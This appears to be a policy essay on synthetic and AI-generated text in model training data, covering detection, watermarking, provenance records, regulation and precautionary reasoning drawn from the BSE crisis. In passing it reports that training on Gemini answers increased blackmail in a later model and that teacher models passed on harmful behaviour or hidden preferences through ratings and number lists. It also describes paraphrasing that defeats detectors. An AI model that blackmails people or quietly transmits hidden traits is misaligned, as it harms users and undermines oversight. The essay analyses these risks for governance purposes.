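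Pew used only English pages from Common Crawl and tested them with an open version of the commercial detector Pangram. The Japanese media blogger kaztaira (2026) reports in *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査* ("'35% made by AI': US survey of new web pages") that the AI-generated share was 9.6 per cent over all pages but 35 per cent for pages published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It was 9.4 per cent on .com sites, 4.6 per cent on .org sites, and 1 per cent or less on American university and government sites.

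If older pages contain almost no AI text, those figures imply that only about 27 per cent of the sample (9.6 divided by 35) dates from after ChatGPT. Most of a web crawl is still old text. Pew's results probably differ from those of Visokay and colleagues because the two studies covered different languages and had different ways of treating pages that the detector missed.

Studies of new material give higher numbers. Researchers at Stanford, Imperial College London and the Internet Archive used a later version of Pangram on archived snapshots from August 2022 to May 2025. Gadget Review's *One-Third of New Websites Are Now AI-Generated, Stanford Study Reveals* reports that about 35 per cent of new websites were AI-generated by the end of that period. beSpacific's *Study Finds A Third of New Websites are AI-Generated* includes a quotation saying that AI text was making the web more cheerful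 and less wordy.

In early 2026 the marketing firm Graphite, which looked only at articles, put the AI-generated share at 50 per cent. It counted an article as AI-generated if AI had written more than half of it. UTS (2026), a page from the University of Technology Sydney, says this figure may be too low. It also points out that people now use AI in so many ways that dividing a text into human and machine parts is often guesswork. For example, someone may draft a paragraph, have a model rewrite it, and then change half the words back.

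A raw count of flagged pages can mislead, particularly when AI text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of AI pages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If it flags 10 per cent of a sample, the best estimate of the true share is

(flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05),

or about 7 per cent. Without their correction, Visokay and colleagues would have greatly overestimated the share of AI text in the years before ChatGPT.

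The estimated share of AI-generated text in a developer's data depends on what it collects. The share is perhaps 10 to 25 per cent in a whole crawl, but more like a third to a half if the developer collects only recent pages to teach its model about recent events.

### How often detectors are wrong

Early detectors of AI text were unreliable. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26 per cent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text, and withdrew it within six months. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors attributed 61 per cent of the essays to AI, probably because people tend to use common words when writing in a second language, as models do.

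The best detectors have since become much better. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several on almost 2,000 human passages and AI versions of them. One detector, Pangram, rarely mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on medium and long texts. But the test used clean English examples from known models, and detectors can do much worse in less favourable conditions. In Visokay and colleagues' non-English test, one detector caught only 15 per cent of AI passages.

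People can also evade detectors deliberately. In a 2023 experiment, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues used a second model to paraphrase AI text. This cut the share that the detector DetectGPT caught from 70 per cent to under 5 per cent, with the false alarm rate fixed at 1 per cent. Newer detectors train on paraphrased text and catch more of it, but newer paraphrasing tools are also better at evading detection.

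There may be a limit to how good detectors can get. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues proved in 2023 that if the statistical distance between human and AI text is D, on a scale from 0 to 1, no detector can rank a random AI text above a random human one more often than

1/2 + D − D²/2

of the time. At D = 0.2, that is 68 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The distance shrinks as models write more like people. It grows with the length of the text, though, because small differences in word choice add up, so a long article can remain detectable when a single sentence is not.

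### Does 6 per cent matter?

Suppose 400 of 1,000 pages are AI-written, and a detector removes 90 per cent of them but also wrongly removes 2 per cent of the human pages. It removes 360 AI pages and 12 human ones, leaving 628 pages, of which 40, or about 6 per cent, are AI-written.

Filtering multiplies the odds that a page is AI-written by (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate), which is about 0.1 here. If the web's AI share rises to 60 per cent, the same detector leaves about 13 per cent. If the detector catches only 15 per cent of AI text, as in the non-English test, filtering lowers a collection's AI share only from 40 to 37 per cent. A developer could therefore have an almost clean English collection and a heavily contaminated one in a smaller language, which also has less old human text to dilute the AI text.

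On current evidence, 6 per cent would probably do little damage to a model's general ability if the developer keeps its older human data. It might eventually stop the model from improving, however. The 6 per cent would be more worrying if it all came from one faulty model, as the Gemini answers that increased blackmail did. Web text comes from many models, and a filter does not identify which ones.

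Losing the 12 human pages could matter too. If the detector mistakes non-native English for AI text, it will disproportionately remove pages by people whose writing is already scarce in the data. Filtering harder to reach 3 per cent might reduce the variety of the data more than the remaining AI text would.

Suppose a regulator limits AI text to 5 per cent of a training set. It can't check the developer's filtered pages with the same detector, because that detector has already removed every page it would flag. With a different detector, the regulator could take a random sample and correct for errors as above, but the result depends heavily on the assumed false alarm rate. If the regulator thinks that rate is 2 per cent and it is really 3 per cent, a developer whose data is 4.5 per cent AI text will appear to have 5.6 per cent and fail the test. Such sampling could show that a collection is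 mostly clean or badly contaminated, but it is too imprecise to support a fine for missing the limit by one point.

### Watermarks and content labels

A watermark, which is a signal that the company running the model adds to its output, makes detection much easier. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model picks each word, and the software makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green words.

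If the key makes half the words green each time, a person writing 200 words will use about 100 green ones, give or take seven. A watermarked text might have 140. The chance of a person reaching that number by accident is less than one in 100 million. If someone rewrites the text so that only 120 words are green, the chance rises to about one in 400, which is too high for sorting billions of web pages. A longer text would make up for this, because 480 green words in 800 are as strong evidence as 140 in 200.

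Watermarking works at commercial scale. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that it had tested its SynthID watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini answers without users rating them any worse. The company said the signal weakens when someone thoroughly rewrites or translates the text, and that it is harder to add to factual answers, such as the name of France's capital, where the model has fewer words to choose from.

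The bigger gap is that not all AI models watermark their text. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had built a text watermark that was 99.9 per cent effective but had not released it. Part of the reason, it reported, was a survey in which almost a third of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival's didn't. A law requiring watermarks can remove that worry for the companies it covers. It can do little about open-weight models, which people run on their own computers, because users can switch the watermark off. If watermarked models produced 70 per cent of the AI text on the web, a developer searching for watermarks would miss the other 30 per cent even if every watermark survived.

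C2PA, the best-known provenance standard, attaches a signed record to a file, listing the camera or program that made it and any later edits. Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all support the standard. The signature makes the record hard to forge, so a valid one can show that a model made a picture. But the record is easy to lose, so a missing one is almost no evidence of whether a model was used. Screenshots don't keep the record, and many websites strip it from uploaded pictures. It is least useful for plain text, because copying a paragraph copies only the words.

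An inspector could also use watermarks to check a company's claim that it had not trained on a particular model's output, without having to see the training data. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta found that a model trained on watermarked text becomes slightly more likely to use the green words. In some tests they could detect this with high confidence even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. The inspector would need the watermark's key, so the company whose model produced the watermarked text would have to cooperate.

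### Records inside the developer's own pipeline

A developer that generates its own training data can identify it from records, without a detector. Its software can record which model wrote each batch, when, and with which instructions, as well as which checks the batch passed and which later models trained on it. Storing these records costs almost nothing compared with generating the text.

These records are useful to the developer too. Google DeepMind's team could replace Gemini's answers to particular prompts with another model's only because it knew which answers Gemini had written. With similar records, a company that finds a fault in an old model can list the later models that trained on its output and test those first. MAFF could not trace feed this way because nobody had recorded which carcasses went into which batch.

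Bought data is harder to trace. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL paid 44 online workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that the workers had used a language model for between 33 and 46 per cent of the summaries. A company that buys "human" answers may therefore be buying AI output without knowing it. Free datasets can also be hard to trace. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 of them in 2023 and found that popular hosting sites left out the licence for over 70 per cent. Licences have legal consequences, so if uploaders often omit them, they are unlikely to have been more careful about recording which model wrote the text.

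Some developers would also lie, and how many would depend on the rule. A company required to keep records would have little reason to falsify them, since it benefits from knowing what is in its data. A cap on synthetic data would give developers more reason to lie, because the data is cheap and often improves the model. A developer would gain by labelling a model's rewrite of a human-written page as "human". Such rewrites made up 15 per cent of the training mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4, and regulators would have to decide how to count them.

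An inspector could check the records against other evidence. Generating billions of words takes computing time, which leaves logs and invoices, and engineers exchange messages about what they are training on. Unannounced checks of this evidence would resemble the abattoir visits of late 1995 more than the paper rules of 1990. They would work best on a few large companies. Someone fine-tuning a downloaded model on a home computer would be about as hard to inspect as a farmer with leftover feed.

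Developers already hold large collections of data whose origin nobody recorded, and a new rule would have to deal with these too. Unlike cattle feed, this data doesn't spoil. Requiring a full history for all of it would mean discarding much of the web, including most of its human writing. A rule could instead require full records for data that a developer generates or buys after a certain date, and have the developer label everything older as being of unknown origin. The label would have to stay with the data when the developer sold or published it. Otherwise a company could obey the rule at home and sell unlabelled data abroad, as British renderers did with their meal.

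## What do the rules require now, and what more has been proposed?

No rule in force in the European Union, the United States or China caps how much AI output a developer may train on. Most existing rules make companies describe their training data or label their models' output. The main exception is a European requirement on data quality, which could, for example, stop a company from using bad synthetic data in a medical product. Lawmakers have postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest.

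| Rule | Who must do what | Binding in December 2026? | Does it restrict training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems must check the origin and quality of their data | Not yet | Yes, through data quality |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data | Yes, with extra time for older models | No |
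| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative systems must mark their output | Yes | No |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI must post a description of their training data | Yes | No |
| China's labelling measures | AI services and online platforms must label AI content | Yes | No |
| China's training-data standard | Developers should check their data for security problems | Formally voluntary | Not by AI origin |
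| NIST generative AI profile | Organisations should assess their share of synthetic data | No | No |
| White House accord | Six companies are to form safety teams and hire outside auditors | No | Not in the measures announced |

### Europe's rule on data quality

Article 10 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff or manufacturers build into medical devices. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine the "origin of data", look for gaps in the data, and check for harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible.

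Article 10 doesn't mention synthetic data, but these duties would cover it. Suppose a company trained a diagnostic system on generated patient records that included too few women with heart attacks. The company would probably be in breach, because the records wouldn't represent the patients and it should have looked for the bias. A regulator could ask to see how the company had checked.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* puts recruitment and education in the first group and medical devices in the second. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready,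 and did not argue that the risks had turned out to be smaller.

The delay may last longer for some products. If a company sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The regulation's explanation of this rule doesn't settle whether retraining an otherwise unchanged system on new synthetic data would count as a significant design change.

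Article 10 could also miss faults from further up the supply chain. A small firm that adapts a general-purpose model for hospitals can examine its own patient records but must rely on the model's developer for information about the original training data. Burden and colleagues call Article 10 insufficient because it puts duties on AI developers but none directly on the companies that supply data.

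### What developers must publish in Europe

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form for this summary, which has a section on synthetic data. The provider must state whether it created AI-generated data to train the model, or had someone create it, and whether the data was text, images or something else. It must also name any general-purpose model on the market that generated the data and link to that model's own summary if there is one.

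These links could form a rough public family tree of AI models. If someone found a dangerous fault in one model, other companies and researchers could search the summaries for models trained on its output. The section also covers AI feedback, where one model judges another's answers. That matters because in one experiment a teacher model passed on harmful behaviour to a student model just by rating the student's words.

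The record of which models were trained on which others' output will have gaps, because developers often use unreleased models as teachers. For an unreleased teacher, the provider has to give only general information, plus a description of the teacher's training data if that data is known and the description is needed to protect other people's rights or prevent evasion of the form's other sections. Without the requirement to describe that data, a company could have a private model rewrite copyrighted books and report only the rewrites.

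The form gives almost no idea of how much synthetic data a model was trained on. Providers don't have to disclose their exact mix of data, and they report the total amount of text in one of three ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. A company that trained a model on 12 trillion tokens would tick the same boxes whether 12 billion of them (0.1 per cent) or 11 trillion (92 per cent) were synthetic.

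It is also unclear how providers should report text that a model has rephrased. The synthetic-data section covers training directly on another model's output but leaves out the use of AI to "clean or enrich data". A web page that a model has completely rewritten seems to belong in that section, but a developer could argue that it had only cleaned the page.

AI text that developers scrape by accident is even harder to see. A large provider must list the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content, but it doesn't have to estimate how much of that content AI wrote. The list will probably omit many small business sites, where Visokay and colleagues found the most AI text.

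The Commission designed the form mainly for other purposes. Its explanatory notice covers copyright, privacy, discrimination, research and competition, but does not mention model collapse. If the Commission had designed the form to detect collapse, it would have asked developers what share of their training data was synthetic and whether they had kept their older human data.

The AI Office can learn more about training data than the public can. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the office on request, and under an annex to the law this must cover the type and provenance of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses "systemic risk", but they must still publish the summary.

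The duty to publish has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of older models may leave gaps if they cannot find the information without disproportionate effort, but they must explain the gaps.

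### Marking AI output in Europe

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, sound and video their systems produce. Companies outside the EU must comply too if people in the EU use the output. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

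Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way. Some companies had started earlier. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic explained how it would mark text from its Claude models. Open-source systems have to comply too. The law firm William Fry reports that the Commission encourages model developers to build the marking into the model, so that companies using it don't have to add the marking themselves.

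If the marks survive, a developer could use them to remove AI text from scraped data. But Article 50 doesn't require anyone to look for them before training. No one has to mark older content either, so most AI text published between 2022 and the summer of 2026 will stay unmarked.

The exemptions matter more for deliberate training on AI output. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says companies need not mark source code, short sequences of numbers, or output that only machines will process. These exemptions are sensible for a rule meant to prevent deception, since few people are likely to be fooled by a list of numbers. But Cloud and colleagues passed a preference for owls from one model to another through lists of numbers and code. Much deliberate synthetic data also fits the exemption for output that only machines will process, because one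 model writes it and another trains on it without anyone reading it.

### California

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation about the data used to train their generative AI systems. The law covers any system that Californians can use and that the developer released or substantially modified after the start of 2022. Developers must describe where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. They must also state whether they used synthetic data generation, but explaining why is optional.

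The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This definition fits a hospital generating imitation patient records better than a company training one chatbot on another's answers, a practice called distillation. A developer could argue that some distillation falls outside the definition, though this would be a strained reading of a law meant to inform the public.

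Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries that mostly describe broad categories of data. A reader can learn that a company generates some of its own training data, but not what share of the total it makes up or how the company checked it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case went on. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices to enforce it.

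California's questions are less useful than Europe's for tracing faults, because California doesn't require developers to name the model that produced their synthetic data. The answers would still be enough to show that a company had falsely denied using synthetic data in public statements.

### China

China's measures for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate content must add a visible label where the content could mislead people. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata that includes the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. Online platforms must check uploaded files for these labels and warn users about content that is, or appears to be, AI-generated.

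This information could help a developer more than a plain "made by AI" mark because it identifies the company responsible. If one company's model turned out to be faulty, developers could search their data for that company's code and remove the files, provided nobody had stripped the labels, but the measures don't require them to do this. A service may give a user content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep records of the transaction for at least six months.

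China's 2023 measures on generative AI also require providers to improve the quality of their training data, including its accuracy and diversity. A developer whose synthetic data had lost most of its variety might break that rule, but the wording is too general to tell when. A more detailed national standard on the security of training data took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but a company applying to offer a chatbot to the public has good reason to follow it.

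Chinese officials have set numerical limits on training data. Under a 2024 technical document, developers were to reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content was illegal or harmful. The limit applied regardless of who or what wrote the text, so a source consisting entirely of harmless AI text would pass.

### Voluntary measures in the United States

The most direct official statement about model collapse is in voluntary guidance published in July 2024 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The guidance, a profile of the risks of generative AI, recommends that organisations assess the proportion of synthetic data in their training sets and check that the data is not too uniform or too dependent on AI output, to reduce concerns about model collapse.

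This is closer to the right question than anything in the European form, but a company that follows the advice and finds that 90 per cent of its data is synthetic doesn't have to report it. The profile also doesn't specify what proportion would be too high, which was sensible in 2024, when researchers could not agree on one.

In September 2026 President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither measure is specifically about training data, but an auditor could ask which models had produced a company's synthetic data. Minimum standards for internal controls are due in January 2027.

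### A trustee for old human data

Burden and colleagues want governments to secure the supply of human data before more of it disappears. They propose a "data trustee", perhaps an international organisation, that would store as much data from before 2022 as it could get and keep collecting newer data that it could verify as human-made. They think data from 2024 may still be clean enough to use. Companies with large clean collections would have to give access to anyone who could show a need, especially newcomers, for a reasonable payment.

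Developers would pay royalties when they trained on the archive, with lower fees or none for non-commercial research. For sensitive material, Burden and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which a developer sends its model to be trained where the data is held and never receives a copy of the data. They would also require popular AI platforms to carry rival services, so that newcomers could collect user feedback.

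Existing competition law is unlikely to achieve this. Under EU law, a newcomer would have to prove that the company holding the data was dominant, that it had abused its position by refusing access, and that it had no good justification, such as privacy or copyright. Germany introduced a special rule on data access in 2021, but Burden and colleagues say it has not yet proved effective. An investor-funded start-up can rarely afford years of litigation against one of the world's largest companies.

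They also describe the main risks of their plan. A hack of a huge central archive of private messages and photographs would be a disaster. Someone could also contaminate the archive deliberately, and every developer that relied on it would then train on the same bad data. Its managers would have to stay trustworthy and independent for decades. These risks are much smaller for an archive of public web pages and published books, but that archive would be less valuable to newcomers because much of its content is already available elsewhere.

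### Subsidies for human data

Another proposal is to pay people to produce human data. The economic argument is that a company that publishes AI text makes the web less useful to every developer but pays none of their costs, so the market produces too little human data. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov (2026), in *The Economics of Model Collapse*, turns this into a formula for the best subsidy per unit of human data:

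s* = KL(q‖p) / 2κ.

Here KL(q‖p) measures how far the models' output has drifted from human data, and κ is the harm to society from each unit of drift. If the drift is 0.34 and κ is 0.85, the value used in the paper's simulations, the subsidy is 0.2. If each unit does twice as much harm (κ = 1.7), the subsidy falls to 0.1. The formula therefore gives a smaller subsidy for preventing drift when the same amount of drift does more harm, and the paper does not explain why.

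The problem seems to come from the derivation, which assumes that raising the subsidy s slightly reduces the cost of collapse at a rate of κKL/2s. The subsidy is best when this benefit equals c, the net cost of raising it a little further. This gives s = κKL/2c, which rises with κ, as expected. The published formula follows only if c equals κ², which the paper doesn't justify. The assumed rate also implies that the cost of collapse becomes infinite as the subsidy approaches zero, but the paper's simulations include markets with no subsidy and finite losses.

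Even a corrected formula would depend on doubtful assumptions. The model assumes that more synthetic data never improves quality, which conflicts with what Kang and colleagues measured. It predicts that when half the data is synthetic, quality will fall 36 per cent in ten generations and keep falling towards zero, but the errors in the accumulation experiments levelled off. It also assumes that officials can tell human data from AI output. If they can't, a subsidy would reward people for passing off AI text as their own, as many of the online workers in the EPFL study probably did.

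In the paper's simulation, the subsidy cuts the synthetic share of the data from 41 to 22 per cent, but model quality also falls by about 1 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that synthetic data lowers quality. Mandatory disclosure achieves about three quarters of the subsidy's benefit and, according to Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, costs less to run. This is weak evidence for disclosure too, given the problems with the paper's model. The basic argument for a subsidy does not depend on the formula. A government could, for instance, pay for recordings in a minority language without knowing the ideal rate.

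### Lineage, tests and caps

A lineage rule would require developers to record which model they started from and where their synthetic data came from. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and data as well as the models' behavior. The European summaries already cover some of this information, but a full record would also include unreleased models and the amount of data from each.

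Companies would object that a competitor could use a lineage record to copy their methods. They could instead file it confidentially with a regulator, which would protect trade secrets but prevent outside researchers from spotting patterns. The record alone also cannot show that a model is faulty.

Mandatory tests across model generations would check for the faults directly. A developer would ask its old and new models the same questions and report any loss of variety or accuracy on rare cases. The tests could start with the warning signs that Xie and Hu list, which would take little effort to check.

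Rare cases are harder. Suppose an old medical model recognises 40 of 50 confirmed cases of a disease and the new one recognises 36. That difference could easily be chance, and a developer would need several hundred cases to reliably detect a drop from 80% to 72%. Regulators would also have to decide which diseases to include, and companies might train their models to do well on those and neglect the rest. Keeping the test cases secret would help, but then someone independent would have to run the tests.

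The most restrictive proposal is a legal cap on the share of synthetic data. It is easy to explain and would preserve demand for human writing, but the share is a poor measure of the danger. A cap of 10 per cent would have prohibited Microsoft's Phi-4, which performed well. It could also allow harmful data, since Gemini's answers to less than 1 per cent of the prompts were enough to increase blackmail in a later model. A cap that counted only unchecked output would make more sense, though regulators would need to define an adequate check for essays as well as for mathematics.

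### Would developers do it anyway?

There is a good case that developers' own interests make most of this regulation unnecessary. Developers lose money if a new model is worse than the last, and they know far more about their data than any official does. No law required Meta to check its model's programming answers or OpenAI to track down the cause of the harmless goblins.

Companies can also move faster than governments, as the pet food makers did over cattle offal. Researchers' understanding of synthetic data has changed so much since 2023 that a detailed law written then would probably have restricted methods that now work well.

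This argument is strongest against caps, since a developer that uses too much bad synthetic data usually bears the loss itself. It is weaker where customers cannot judge the quality of what they are buying. Suppose two companies sell medical models with the same average score, but only one has spent money on testing rare diseases. A hospital that cannot tell the difference will choose the cheaper model, and the careful company will have less reason to keep testing. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 in the market for used cars, where sellers know about defects that buyers can't see.

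Self-interest also depends on who is liable when something goes wrong. Burden and colleagues expect the risk of liability to make developers careful about contaminated data. But the law firm CMS's *The Data Drought* (2026) warns that people who use AI at work may be more exposed than developers, for example if a tool trained on poor synthetic data invents a court case or gets a financial figure wrong. A hospital sued over a missed diagnosis would struggle to recover its losses from the developer unless it could show the model was at fault, and it would need the developer's records to trace that fault to the training data.

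## How much evidence should a regulator need before acting?

How much evidence a regulator needs depends on what it wants to do. A cheap, easily reversed measure can be worth taking on a small chance of serious harm, while a very expensive one may not be worth taking even if the harm is certain. In 1988 nobody knew whether people could catch BSE, but MAFF didn't need to know that to remove sick cows from the food supply. It would have needed strong evidence of a very large danger to justify slaughtering the national herd.

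### A threshold for each measure

Suppose there is a probability p that a practice is harmful. Call the loss if it is harmful L, the share of that loss that a measure would avert r, and the cost of the measure C. On average, the measure pays for itself when

p × L × r > C.

The evidentiary threshold, meaning the probability above which the measure is worthwhile, is therefore

C / (r × L).

A regulator can calculate this threshold without knowing p, and then only has to judge whether p is above or below it. That is much easier than estimating p when the threshold is very low or very high.

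Cummings reports in *Learning the Lessons of the BSE Crisis* that in April 2000 the government expected the crisis to have cost the Exchequer a net £3.7 billion by the end of the 2001/02 financial year. Removing the sick cattle of 1987 and early 1988 would have cost about £1.5 million. If that had prevented the whole loss, the threshold for acting would have been a probability of about 0.04 per cent. If it had prevented only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would have been 0.4 per cent, or one in 250. A minister could have accepted the Southwood Working Party's view that the risk was "remote" and still thought it higher than one in 250.

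Slaughtering the herd would have cost at least £12 billion. Even if the harm had been certain and the slaughter had prevented all of it, the government would have avoided only £3.7 billion in costs. The measure therefore fails on financial grounds alone, because the threshold probability of harm is more than 300 per cent.

### What hindsight does to these figures

Nobody in 1988 could have known that the loss would reach £3.7 billion. An official at the time might instead have feared losing £500 million of beef exports. The threshold for removing the sick cattle would then have been 0.3 per cent, or 3 per cent if the measure averted a tenth of the loss. This smaller loss gives a higher threshold, but it is still low for a fatal disease that resembled one in humans.

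The cost of compensation would also have grown, reaching £185 million at £1,000 for each of Britain's roughly 185,000 cases. With a loss of £3.7 billion, the threshold for acting would be 5 per cent if the policy averted the whole loss, or 50 per cent if it averted a tenth. On money alone, the case for a lasting policy was therefore much weaker than the case for the first step.

But the £3.7 billion leaves out the deaths and private businesses' losses. In *Rational Assessment of Risk Predictions*, submitted to Parliament in October 2002, Newby and Thomas estimated how many lives each measure had saved. They credited the feed ban with thousands, and the compensation orders and the offal ban with hundreds each. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, about double the figure that British road planners used in the late 1990s, saving even 100 lives would be worth £200 million, more than the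 entire compensation bill. The estimates depend on Newby and Thomas's own model of the outbreak, but they would have to be more than double the true numbers for compensation to have cost more than it was worth.

Acting late also accounted for much of the £3.7 billion. According to Newby and Thomas, the measures introduced after March 1996 cost around £1 billion a year and saved at most about ten lives, because earlier and much cheaper measures had already removed most of the danger. A single year's spending therefore came to at least £100 million per life saved. In April 1996 SEAC received a forecast that deaths would number in the hundreds, which proved right. Its chairman, though reluctant to make any estimate, then suggested that the number might reach 500,000. With only ten known cases, the government could not be sure of the lower forecast, but it seems to have planned for the higher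 one.

A death toll of 500,000 would have changed the answer on slaughtering the herd. At £2 million each, those deaths would be a loss of £1 trillion, and the threshold for a £12 billion slaughter would fall to 1.2 per cent. With the 178 deaths that Britain has recorded, the slaughter is clearly not worth its cost. The formula is least reliable in cases like this, where the result depends on a huge loss that nobody can estimate. A regulator can at least try low, middle and high figures to see whether the decision changes. Removing the first sick cows looks worthwhile at nearly all of these figures, while slaughtering the herd looks worthwhile only at the highest.

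### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with weak evidence through the precautionary principle, whose versions vary widely in strength. The best known, in the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration, holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't establish when regulators should act. It would have done little to sway John MacGregor, whose reasons for leaving sick cows in the food supply were about money and exports.

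The European Commission's communication of February 2000 is more practical. It applies when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern". Regulators should then choose a proportionate measure, examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the evidence improves. A regulator who followed this advice would make much the same comparison as the one in the formula.

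Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature holds that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in the United States in 1998, requires the proponent of an activity to prove the case for it.

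The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. For example, keeping vaccines grown in cattle serum in use might have infected children with BSE, but withdrawing them would have left children exposed to measles. A rule against any risk that science cannot exclude would have forbidden both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they notice some dangers, especially vivid ones, and forget the dangers of the alternative.

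In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle, under which a regulator should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if three conditions hold. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the regulator cares little about the gains from taking the risk, and the other options could realistically end in catastrophe. Removing sick cows from the food supply met these conditions fairly well, since the country gave up very little by not eating them. A ban on synthetic data would fail the second condition, because developers and their customers care a great deal about what they would lose.

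Daniel Steel, another philosopher, proposed a consistency test in a 2015 book. The standard of evidence used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Suppose a regulator wants to ban synthetic data from medical models because it might harm patients, though nobody has confirmed that it does. The ban might also harm patients by delaying better models, and nobody has confirmed that either. A standard loose enough to support the ban would therefore also forbid it. A duty to keep records passes the test, since it is hard to think of a comparable way it could harm patients. Steel also requires regulators to prefer less costly precautions among those that pass. His test answers Sunstein's objection, but regulators applying it still have to compare the harms on both sides.

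These arguments assume that people know what kind of harm to worry about. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which includes van Zwanenberg and Millstone's chapter, separates uncertainty, in which people can describe the harm but not its probability, from ignorance, in which they cannot describe the harm. BSE in 1988 was a case of uncertainty, while the damage chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did to the ozone layer was a case of ignorance until 1974. No one can calculate a threshold for a harm that no one has thought of, so for ignorance the agency recommends long-term monitoring and avoiding dependence on a single technology. For synthetic data, the second recommendation is an argument against letting one teacher model supply most of an industry's training data.

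### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The formula treats the decision as now or never, but a regulator can often wait for better evidence. Suppose a year of research would settle whether a practice is harmful. Acting now costs C for certain. Waiting, and then acting only if the research confirms the harm, costs C plus the irreversible damage done during the year, h, but only with probability p. Acting now is therefore better when

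p × h > (1 − p) × C.

If there is a 10 per cent chance of harm, and that harm would cause £50 million of damage during the year, waiting is the better choice for any measure that costs more than about £5.6 million. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping an option open in this way has a value that a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

Irreversibility can be a reason to act or a reason not to. Nobody could undo an infection from BSE, but slaughtering 12 million cattle would also have been irreversible. A policy of removing sick cows was much easier to reverse, since the ministry could have dropped it at any time and lost only what it had already spent.

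Waiting is useful only if regulators learn something in the meantime. In the winter of 1987–88, waiting another six months was unlikely to show whether people could catch BSE, because the incubation period was too long. *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows* (Aldy and Viscusi, 2013) points out that consumers could not learn from experience either. Infected beef looked and smelled normal, and by the time people fell ill, it was too late for a change of diet to help. Researchers can test AI models for many faults within weeks, so regulators have a better reason to wait before taking expensive measures against synthetic data, provided that someone is running the tests.

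Some evidence disappears while a regulator waits. If a developer does not record which model wrote a batch of training data in 2026, nobody may be able to find out in 2030. Web pages from before 2022 also disappear as their owners close sites. Records and archives are therefore worth starting early, even if few people end up needing them.

### Who should have to prove what?

The burden of proof determines whether a product can be sold while nobody knows if it is safe. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but for most other products, critics must show that the product does harm. The European Environment Agency calls the choice of a level of proof a political decision because it determines who suffers if the decision turns out to be wrong.

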